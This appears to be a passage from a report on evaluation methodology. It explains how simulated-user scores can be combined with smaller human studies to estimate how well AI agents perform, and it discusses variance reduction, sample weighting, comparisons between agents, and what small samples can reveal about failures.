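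The corrected estimate of 64% is also slightly less precise than the human result alone, which has a standard error of 7 points. With a very large simulated run, this correction improves precision only if human success rises by more than half a point for each point of simulated success. In the medical trial, the corresponding increases for the level of care were 0.20 to 0.33 points, so adding the simulated patients this way would have made the estimate less precise.

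A safer formula uses the simulated scores only as far as they predict the human ones:

estimate = h + b × (s_all − s_sample)

Here h is the human success rate on the sample, s_all and s_sample are the simulated rates on all tasks and on the sample, and b is the slope. If r is the correlation between human and simulated results, the variance of the estimate is about 1 − r² times what it would be without the simulated results. A correlation of 0.64, similar to that of the trained simulated user in *ChatBench*, would reduce the variance about as much as testing 1.7 times as many tasks with people. At the untrained simulated user's correlation of 0.4, the factor is only 1.2.

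The sample of tasks has to represent the whole benchmark. Seshadri and colleagues chose equal numbers of tasks from each difficulty group, so the simulated success rate was 50% on their 18 tasks but about 68% on all 115. Estimating human success on the full set would require weighting each group's success rate by its share of the 115 tasks.

Testing one agent with people also provides little information about how well another would do. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B when each received the questions directly, but only 5 to 9 points more accurate when people used them. To check a simulated ranking, researchers have to test every agent with people, preferably on the same tasks. A test with 50 tasks per agent could confirm a large lead but not a lead of a few points.

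Small samples are more useful for discovering how an agent fails. A single conversation in which a customer misunderstands the agent's question shows that this can happen, even if it never occurred in 500 simulated runs. The absence of a failure is weaker evidence, because a failure that appears in none of 50 conversations could still occur in up to about 6% of conversations with real customers.
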